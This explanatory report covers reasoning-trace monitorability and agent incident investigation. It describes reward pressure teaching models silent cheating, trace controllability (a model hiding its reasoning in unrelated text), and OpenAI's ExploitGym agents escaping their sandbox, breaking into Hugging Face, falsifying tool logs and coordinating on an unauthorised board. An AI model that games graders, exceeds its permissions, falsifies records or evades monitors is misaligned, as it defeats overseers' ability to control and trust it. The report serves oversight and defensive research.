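To see how this can happen, suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard programming task. An attempt earns 1 point if it passes the tests and the monitor doesn't flag its trace, and 0 otherwise. The advantages below use DeepSeek-AI's formula, which compares each attempt with the rest of its group.

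| Type of attempt | Number | Advantage without the penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 1 | +1.13 | +2.08 |
| Tries honestly and fails | 9 | −0.88 | −0.48 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 4 | +1.13 | −0.48 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 2 | +1.13 | +2.08 |

The penalty makes training discourage open cheating, as intended. But it also makes training reinforce silent cheating more strongly, and silent cheating now accounts for two of the three attempts that training reinforces. The monitor can't correct this because it penalises only the cheating it finds in the trace.

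*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, a 2026 paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, sorts rewards on the trace by how they interact with the reward for the result. The two rewards conflicted in Baker and colleagues' experiment, because cheating to pass the tests required reasoning that the monitor penalised. DeepSeek-AI's reward for keeping R1's traces in one language probably did less harm, because it affected their wording but did not penalise what they revealed.

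### When graders see the trace by accident

A developer can apply this kind of pressure without meaning to. During reinforcement learning, a language model often grades the attempts. If the grading model receives the trace along with the answer, anything in the trace can affect the grade.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that the company had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models. OpenAI discovered the mistake with a new automated detection system. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

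A grader that accidentally had access to the reasoning trace scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that this access made no measurable difference to the grades, and that monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI, and says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

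Training could still have suppressed rare statements. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader had marked those attempts down. They would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. The model could have learned to stop mentioning the goal without any visible change in its average scores. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed something of this kind. A better estimate would require knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did in total, which is commercially sensitive.

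Anthropic exposed a larger share of its traces to the reward system. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed them in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed traces in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.

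Redwood suggests that Anthropic could have caught the larger error by reading 100 random examples of what its graders received. If 8% contained traces, the chance of seeing at least one would be over 99.9%. For the smaller error, the chance would be about 1%. A more sensitive check is to change only the trace and see whether the grade changes.

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. OpenAI's disclosure came afterwards, so even specialists who study these models had not been able to tell that the pressure was there.

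### Pressure that arrives through the answer

Rewards on the final answer can change the trace even when no grader sees the trace, because the same weights produce both. Suppose a developer penalises medical answers that cite a colleague's opinion as a reason. Training makes the model less likely to write "your colleague favours C" in its answer, and may also make it less likely to write this in the trace. The doctor's model could then stop mentioning the note in its trace even though the note still affects its answer.

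Researchers call this spillover. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that spillover affects monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI did. Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist, guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do. He thinks this is mainly because Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between the trace and the answer, and sometimes do their thinking in the answer.

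Rewarding correct answers does not seem to cause the same harm. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic found this training made traces more faithful at first, then had little further effect. Rewards for how an answer reads are more likely to cause harm, because they teach the model what not to write.

Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, and a new model may learn from that text to leave things out of its trace. Removing the reward that originally led to the omissions would not undo this.

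### Displayed traces, user ratings and summaries

Seeing a model's reasoning may affect how users rate its response, even if the developer asks them only about the answer. In the experiments on trust, Fernandes and colleagues' participants found a system more appealing when it displayed reasoning, and Palod and colleagues' participants found a polished, one-sided argument helpful more often than the raw trace. A developer that trained a model on ratings like these could end up rewarding traces that read like one-sided arguments. Neither experiment trained a model on its participants' ratings, so the size of this effect is unknown.

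The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) declines to recommend that developers publish raw traces, because publication could expose developers to outside pressure to "sanitize" the traces.

R1 gives this argument some support, since DeepSeek both displayed the model's traces and trained it to write more readable ones. But hidden traces have come under pressure too. The accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic was internal, and OpenAI's users could not see the raw traces of the affected models. Public display may add to the pressure, but it can't explain these cases.

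A separate summary can protect the raw trace from pressure to please users only if the reasoning model is never trained on users' reactions to the summary. Suppose the raw trace in the doctor example contains the sentence "The senior colleague prefers C, so go with C." If the summariser keeps the sentence, doctors may rate the response poorly. Training the reasoning model on those ratings would teach it to leave the sentence out of its trace.

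If the summariser always drops the sentence, the ratings no longer depend on it, which removes that pressure on the trace. But the doctors then don't see the sentence they most needed. A summary therefore protects the trace from ratings only to the extent that it hides the trace's contents from users.

A developer could avoid this trade-off by collecting ratings only from people who see the answer but not the reasoning. That would protect the trace whether the product displayed summaries or raw text, so worries about ratings are a weak reason for withholding raw traces.

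### Training for brevity

Long traces are slow and expensive, so developers also train models to write less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested the effect on three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 2,223 competition mathematics problems and three methods. ThinkPrune cuts off every attempt at a fixed length. A group length penalty favours correct attempts that are shorter than others at the same problem. The last method, L1, puts a target length in the prompt and penalises any departure from it:

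reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α × |target length − actual length|

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tested L1 at three target lengths, which made 15 combinations of model and training.

They first used Mayne and colleagues' gain score to measure how much a trace helped other models predict decisions in similar cases. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations, but some models wrote far less with no drop in the score.

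| Model and method | Reduction in trace length | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, group penalty | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, group penalty | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

Most of the losses came from models answering less consistently, which no explanation could make up for. On a diabetes task, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a medium L1 target, it answered yes for 91% of those patients and about half of the prediabetic ones. Its traces still gave glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

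Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested a cue much like the note in the doctor's prompt. They added a sentence to medical questions stating that most colleagues, or most doctors, favoured a particular wrong option. A monitor read only the trace and judged whether the sentence had influenced the answer. The monitor's score (g-mean²) usually fell by 0.1 or less after training for brevity. With the shortest L1 target, it fell by more than 0.2 on all three models, and on Qwen3-4B it dropped from 0.87 to 0.62.

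The shortened traces hid the cue's influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B's traces often stopped mentioning the cue. Among its responses that gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40%, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the colleagues but presented them as agreeing with its own clinical argument, and the share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A doctor could easily miss the influence in these cases, because the trace mentions the colleagues' opinion and appears to treat it as a side remark.

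Shorter traces lowered the monitor's score much less when the cue was a user's own preferences or political views, perhaps because a model can acknowledge such an influence in one sentence. The score never fell by more than 0.08, even for traces up to 70% shorter.

How much training shortened a model's traces mattered more than their final length. Olmo3-7B with the shortest L1 target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 on the medical test, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. A naturally concise model may therefore be easier to monitor than a wordy one trained to be brief.

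Other experiments also give mixed results. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a model that had to keep track of coin flips and was forced by a length penalty into abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with certainty. These experiments do not settle how brevity training would affect a leading model working as an agent, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test.

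### Control over the trace as a warning sign

Researchers can't easily reproduce every incentive a model might have to hide its reasoning, so they instead measure controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its trace. OpenAI's test, CoT-Control, pairs more than 13,000 benchmark questions with such instructions, for example to avoid certain words. The score is the share of traces that comply.

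In early 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuringly low scores, between 0.1% and 15.4%, for 13 models instructed to control their reasoning traces. The models often wrote in their traces that they were failing to follow the instruction, but kept failing. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and reinforcement learning reduced it. Reinforcement learning cut one small model's score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

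OpenAI described the test as a canary, an early warning that models were getting better at shaping or hiding their reasoning. Within months the scores rose sharply. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI reported these figures in GPT-6 Astra's system card:

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Short traces are easier to control, and Astra tends to write short ones, so figures are comparable only for traces of similar length. For example, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning and OpenAI says that's a good sign* gives 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that figure is for traces of 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens.

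Two examples in the system card show different kinds of control. In one, Astra had to alternate capital and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. It did so throughout, but the calculation was still readable. In the other, it had to answer a trivia question while thinking about something else. Its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, and its answer was correct.

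A monitor could learn nothing about the answer from that second trace. But the question required only recall, so Astra could answer it without writing any reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning in unrelated text when a task required that reasoning. If that holds, Astra's control over its trace is most dangerous when misbehaviour requires little written reasoning.

The cause of the increase is unknown. Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the pattern reported earlier in the year. OpenAI is fairly confident that significant direct grading of traces did not cause the increase, and quite confident that changes to the architecture did not. The increase accompanied Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. One possible explanation is that a model that relies less on its trace to solve problems can more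 easily put other content in it.

High controllability weakens one reason for trusting a clean trace, which was that models couldn't have cleaned it up if they had tried.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same block of layers several times before writing each token, so it can do more computation per token. Running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once, but the model stores only half as many layers. The results of each loop stay inside the network as numbers, and researchers call this process latent reasoning.

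Raschka points out in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that reusing layers, as looped models do, doesn't suppress written reasoning, though it may reduce the need for it. Making a model bigger can also reduce that need. Looping is a milder change than passing hidden information from one token to the next without limit, because a looped model's hidden computation ends each time it writes a token.

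In September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. The public evidence comes partly from press reports and partly from the company:

| Question | Press reports | OpenAI's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Does Astra use recurrent depth? | Yes, in part of the network | Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but did not deny it |
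| How deep is its computation? | OpenAI limited the looping to keep the trace legible | Within a factor of two of GPT-4's |
| Did the design make Astra harder to monitor? | Some safety researchers feared that it would | Architecture does not explain the rise in controllability |

On the first question, Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping, which would amount to confirming that they used it. But the statements he quotes from Pachocki don't mention looping. On the last question, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak went beyond the system card by attributing the fall in monitorability itself to greater intelligence and not to architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*

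A factor of two could still matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to handle tasks twice as long without writing out its reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The post expresses limited confidence in the estimate and predicts that extra loops would help less than extra layers. The comparison with GPT-4 also doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't show whether depth explains the difference between Astra and Sol.

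Researchers disagree about how much hidden computation is safe. Fabien Roger has proposed a limit of 100,000 sequential operations between readable words. He estimates that GPT-3 performs about 400 for each token, so it could loop 250 times and stay within the limit. Geoffrey Irving, who consulted experts on the theory of computation, argues that such a limit gives little protection unless it is very low.

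Many of the critics worry more about later models than about Astra. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops. This worked in an academic model called Huginn, which its developers trained with up to 32 loops and then ran with 64, but it isn't clear that so many loops would be practical in a much larger model. Companies have commercial reasons to try. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, and notes that hidden reasoning is harder for rivals to copy.

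### What developers have promised

OpenAI has made the clearest commitment, saying it will not apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models. The promise covers only direct pressure, not spillover from rewards on the answer. OpenAI kept the policy after the accidental grading, but described it as something it "aims" to do while it improves its internal checks.

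Anthropic's position has been less clear. Redwood Research says Claude Opus 4's traces were exposed because Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid training on them at all. Anthropic described the later exposures as technical errors, which implies it was trying to avoid them by then. Redwood adds that preserving monitorability was not one of Anthropic's top priorities, because its risk reports did not rely on it much.

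The Frontier Model Forum recommends a weaker norm. It says developers should, "all else equal", prefer not to train traces to "look nice" and should prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps. The Forum allows other considerations to override both recommendations. Its main example is process supervision, which rewards individual reasoning steps and may improve safety even if it makes traces less reliable for monitoring. Google belongs to the Forum, which is an industry body, but the recommendations do not commit Google to training Gemini this way.

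Promises about training also can't prevent a decline in monitorability that has other causes, and OpenAI believes Astra's decline does. OpenAI has said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it did not define the limit. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, wants developers to agree on shared bounds for monitorability so that they don't race to the bottom, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Such a bound would apply whether the cause was a reward, a length penalty or a new architecture. The companies would have to adopt a common test before they could enforce it.

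## Keeping agents' traces as records for investigating incidents

A monitor reads an agent's trace while someone can still stop the agent, but an investigator reads it after the harm and needs the record to be complete, in order and unaltered. The largest investigation so far examined a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. The traces showed why the agents acted as they did, but the surrounding records had gaps and some false entries.

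### What an investigator needs

Suppose the hospital connects the doctor's system to its prescribing software, so that the system can order drugs itself. It orders drug C, and the patient comes to harm. The hospital can see the order in its files, but an investigator has to find out why the system placed it and whether it would do so again.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from fields such as aviation and sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task or a tool with too much access. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. These errors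 are the most immediate causes of harm, but system and contextual factors give rise to them.

Identifying a cause takes several kinds of record:

| Record | In the hospital's case | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The doctor's question, the colleague's note and the software firm's instructions | Whether someone steered the agent towards C |
| Model version and settings | The exact model and the software around it | Whether a recent update changed its behaviour, and how to rerun the case |
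| Raw trace | The comparison of the four drugs | What the agent may have overlooked or misread |
| Tool calls and results | The request for kidney tests, the results and the order | What information the agent had and what it did |
| Timestamps | The time of each step | Whether the results arrived before the order |
| Permissions | The right to order drugs without a doctor's signature | Why nothing stopped the order |

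### What the trace adds to an action log

The action log might show the agent requesting the kidney results, receiving them and ordering a full dose of C. That sequence fits all four kinds of cognitive error. In the trace, the agent might never mention the results, or it might read them as normal. It might recognise that the kidneys are failing but still decide on a full dose, or it might plan a reduced dose that it then fails to enter. The hospital would fix each error differently.

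The investigator has to test the leads a trace provides, because a model can use a result without mentioning it, as the experiments with hints showed. If the trace suggests that the agent misread the results, the investigator can rerun the case with the results in another format.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could lead the assistant to reveal confidential information. The public record doesn't show whether the model mistook those instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway, but its traces might. Public databases of AI incidents rarely help with such questions, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions.

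### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each task requires an agent to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some of the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI dates the main intrusion to July 11–13. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

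OpenAI then let two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist study the agents' records at its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI published its own report on August 26, the same day as the independent one.

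The traces showed that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how a grader worked. They believed, wrongly, that this grader would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. Press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but within hours of finding one another, the agents had already worked out how to produce a valid flag for any task.

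An AI system classified the motives stated in the traces of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found interest in the grader in 97 cases and interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The researchers did not check these labels closely, and they note that the two motives are hard to separate. OpenAI's report nevertheless describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. The distinction matters for prevention because blocking access to the solutions would not have removed the agents' reason to study the grader.

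The traces also showed that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Investigators cannot tell from an action log whether an agent misunderstood its limits or understood them and carried on. Only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

The traces are weaker evidence of what the agents did not intend. Wijk and colleagues found little reasoning about deceiving people, as opposed to deceiving automated checks, but they caution that their searches could have missed stronger examples. The agents could also have left such reasoning out of their traces.

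### Missing times and missing transcripts

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it did not have the time or computing power to reconstruct those timestamps. When hundreds of agents copy one another, investigators need the order of events to tell which agent started a behavior.

Wijk and colleagues therefore estimated the times. They looked for points where an agent happened to receive the current time, for example in a web server's reply, and spaced the entries between two such points evenly. If an agent received the time 14:00 and later 14:10, with nine entries in between, they would assign 14:03 to the third entry.

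To test the method, they hid each known time in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in stretches with few known times.

The first sets of transcripts were also incomplete. OpenAI had picked about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, and these contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. For the third visit, it supplied nearly 1,200, which it found with a simple search for use of the message board.

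To check this larger set, the researchers had AI agents take 100 random messages from the board and search the transcripts for each message's author. The search found the likely author of 99 messages and the exact action that posted 93 of them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were still missing small parts, often because an agent's computing environment had reset.

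Without the separate record of the board, they could hardly have known what was missing. A hospital could run the same check by randomly sampling orders from its prescribing software and looking for each one in the agent's log.

### False entries

On their third visit, Wijk and colleagues discovered that agents had falsified some of the records. In at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, the log of a tool call did not match what had happened. The agents aimed to use false entries to make a flag look legitimate to the grader. All the cases found were small tests and easy to spot. The researchers looked for subtler falsification and found none, but their search also missed some tampering they knew about. They saw no agent succeed in changing earlier entries.

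OpenAI's report is more reassuring. It says that none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its "graders or monitors ultimately see". Yet the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators contained the false entries. Both accounts could be true if graders and monitors read a different log, but the report does not say whether they do.

The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning text, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read it. At least 20% of them expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but a search found no plans to manipulate the reasoning. This helped the investigators. In one transcript, for example, a test command returned a planted word instead of its real output, and the agent then noted in its reasoning that the spoof had worked.

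Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents didn't alter their reasoning traces. One possibility they raise is that the models may not have learned to account for graders reading the traces, because OpenAI tries not to train on them. If so, avoiding optimisation pressure on traces helps preserve evidence as well as support monitoring. An agent that expected an investigator to read its trace might behave differently.

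### AI analysts that sided with the agents

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI provided. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check.

GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository under a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewing the case suggested the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue,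 watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

The agents also gave ordinary English words private meanings, so a reader who does not know those meanings will misunderstand the traces. For example, the agents described themselves as "poisoned" once they had seen a flag in a way they thought the grader would reject.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have. Future investigators could use another company's model and mix in transcripts with known misconduct to measure how much misconduct the analyst misses. The researchers also point out that without AI they could not have done the work in the time they had.

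### What OpenAI found when it looked back

After the incident, OpenAI searched the traces, actions and outputs of past training and evaluation runs, covering millions of attempts. It found that cheating and attempts to probe the computing environment beyond what the task allowed had both increased in the training that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common as before, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which made it more likely to recur.

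OpenAI could search for precursors of the attack only because it had kept traces that nobody had a particular reason to read at the time. The transcripts from July show how the attack unfolded, but the behaviour behind it had developed earlier. OpenAI published trend lines without the underlying traces. It also designed the search around behaviour it already knew about, so it could have missed other kinds of precursors.

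OpenAI also states that its current trace monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI gives no false alarm rate, and an alert helps only if people act on it. On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research environment. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. Under OpenAI's new rules, teams handling a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

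### Objections to the terms of access

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven agreed questions and to events between June 26 and July 13. The researchers could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 excerpts from the raw traces, so many of the published "quotations" are paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

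They also could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had also cut off its own researchers' access to it. So nobody could test the motives stated in the traces by changing a prompt and seeing whether an agent still joined the attack. OpenAI's published report also leaves out a basic record, the prompt it gave the agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

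The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, as saying the investigation covered only a small part of events, and arguably not the most important part. On July 19, after the period under review, agents gained extensive control over some of OpenAI's infrastructure. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that inspectors already examine nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have trade secrets. In November, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called the work "not exactly a complete study".

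Wijk and colleagues are more positive. They call it an excellent precedent that OpenAI invited them back twice when they found gaps and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their editorial judgements.

METR's requests in July included running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators got the interviews and, eventually, most of the transcripts. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents wrote and did that week, but much weaker evidence of how training produced the behaviour.

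### Making a log hard to falsify

In October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure. Standard computer security methods can protect a log against later changes.

The most basic safeguard is to keep the log where the agent cannot write to it. A separate system, with its own passwords, receives each entry as it occurs. In the Hugging Face incident, agents often edited or deleted log files inside their own environments, but this did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because a different mechanism recorded them.

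Append-only storage allows entries to be added but not changed or deleted. If an entry is wrong, someone adds a correction and the original stays visible. Some systems apply this restriction even to administrators until a set date, which protects the log from tampering by the company as well as by the agent.

A cryptographic hash makes a change detectable. It is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same one. A log can link its entries by including each fingerprint in the next:

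fingerprint of entry n = hash(fingerprint of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

Suppose entry 40 is the patient's kidney result and entry 41 is the order for C. If someone later alters the result, the fingerprint of entry 40 changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all to hide the change. The hospital can detect this by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour. Each fingerprint is a few dozen characters long and does not disclose the patient's data. If the log's fingerprints no longer match the auditor's copies, someone has changed the log.

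None of this guarantees that an entry was true when it was recorded. The falsified tool records in the Hugging Face incident were false when they entered the transcript, so a chain of hashes would have preserved them as they were. To expose them, an investigator needs an independent record from the system that received the tool call. For example, if the agent's log shows an order for 50 mg and the prescribing software recorded one for 100 mg, one of the two records is wrong.

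A secure log can likewise prove that the model generated the trace at the recorded time, but not that the trace gives the real reason for the order.

### Privacy, zero retention and cost

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. They suggest longer periods where harm is more likely or more severe, such as when agents help with financial decisions. Published incident reports could contain redacted logs, and investigators could get fuller versions on request. They cite the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a policy violation.

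Thirty days can be too short a time to keep traces. Doctors might take months to connect a patient's decline with a drug. In OpenAI's case, agents first posted on a shared message board on May 12, more than two months before the company linked its agents to the break-in. Under a 30-day limit, the company would have deleted the earliest evidence by then.

Keeping traces longer increases the risk to privacy. The doctor's trace contains the patient's medical details, and perhaps the agent's own guesses, such as that the patient drinks heavily. A hospital can reduce the risk and limit the damage from a leak by storing names separately, encrypting the traces and requiring two people to approve access. It can also delete traces on schedule unless someone reports an incident, so that they cannot leak later.

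Some customers therefore have zero-retention agreements, under which the developer does not store their data by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest restricting who qualifies for such agreements.

Under a zero-retention agreement, the hospital may hold the only copy of an encrypted trace, while the developer holds the key needed to read it. An investigator would need both of them to cooperate. One advantage is that the developer cannot quietly change the hospital's copy. But the trace can be read only if the software firm saved the encrypted text and the developer still has the key, so the hospital should cover both points in its contracts.

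If the developer refuses to decrypt the trace, the hospital still has the prompts, tool calls, results and answer, and can rerun the case without the colleague's note. The rerun requires the same model version, which the developer may have withdrawn by then.

Storing the traces for a single investigation costs little. A million tokens of English text takes up about 4 megabytes, so 1,300 transcripts of 5 million tokens each would need about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The main expense is reading them, which took $400,000 in API credits. Cost is therefore a better reason to analyse only some traces than to delete the rest, although a developer with a billion users would pay much more for storage.

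### What the law requires

No major AI law in the European Union or the United States expressly requires companies to keep raw reasoning traces. The EU's AI Act comes closest, with general duties to keep logs.

| Law | Main duty | Does it mention reasoning traces? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk systems must log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep logs under their control for at least six months | No | Originally August 2, 2026, since postponed (see below) |
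| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must document and report serious incidents | No | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours | No | January 1, 2027 |

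In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to the doctor's system, if it counts as a medical device that needs outside approval.

Article 12 requires logging of events relevant to certain purposes, including identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. A regulator could argue that a trace serves these purposes, but a provider could reply that prompts, actions and results are enough. Organizations also have to keep logs only if the logs are "under their control." A hospital or software firm that receives only encrypted text has no readable trace to keep, and the duty to keep logs does not clearly oblige the model's developer to supply one.

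The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days and within 10 if someone has died. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule preserves the system as evidence but does not specify which records of the agent's reasoning the provider must have. The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it will not take effect until the postponed dates.

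Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which asked companies to report the chain of events behind an incident "as far as it is reconstructable". Under that wording, a company that kept poor records would have less to report. The Act also excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it may not cover incidents in internal tests like OpenAI's.

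In the United States, reporting incidents like OpenAI's is still voluntary, according to Representative Suhas Subramanyam, quoted in The Indian Express. There is no general federal duty to report, but California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which it defines narrowly. Most of the categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has caused harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. For an incident that qualifies, the developer has to submit only the date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model.

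Ordinary evidence law can reach further than any of these statutes. In US federal courts, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records, which could include traces. If the patient's family complained within a month, the developer might have to suspend its normal deletion. But if they waited six months, a developer with a 30-day limit could already have lawfully deleted the trace.

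## What outsiders can verify, and the rules on access and explanation

Anyone who can read a reasoning step can try to check whether it is valid, but testing whether the step produced the answer requires experiments on the model. Measuring monitorability requires raw traces from runs in which the tester already knows how the model behaved. Few outsiders have the access to do all three with a leading commercial model. The law gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation but does not specify whether a trace counts as one.

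### What each reader can check

| Reader | What they usually see | Are the steps valid? | Did the steps produce the answer? | How monitorable is the trace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The answer, perhaps with a summary | Can check the steps on display | Cannot test | Cannot test |
| Business deploying the model | Prompts, tool calls, answers, summaries and encrypted traces | Can check the steps on display | Can test the effect of inputs, but not of steps | Can test monitors that read actions and summaries |
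| Independent researcher | Everything in open-weight models, and what any customer sees in closed ones | Can check open models fully | Can test open models | Can test open models |
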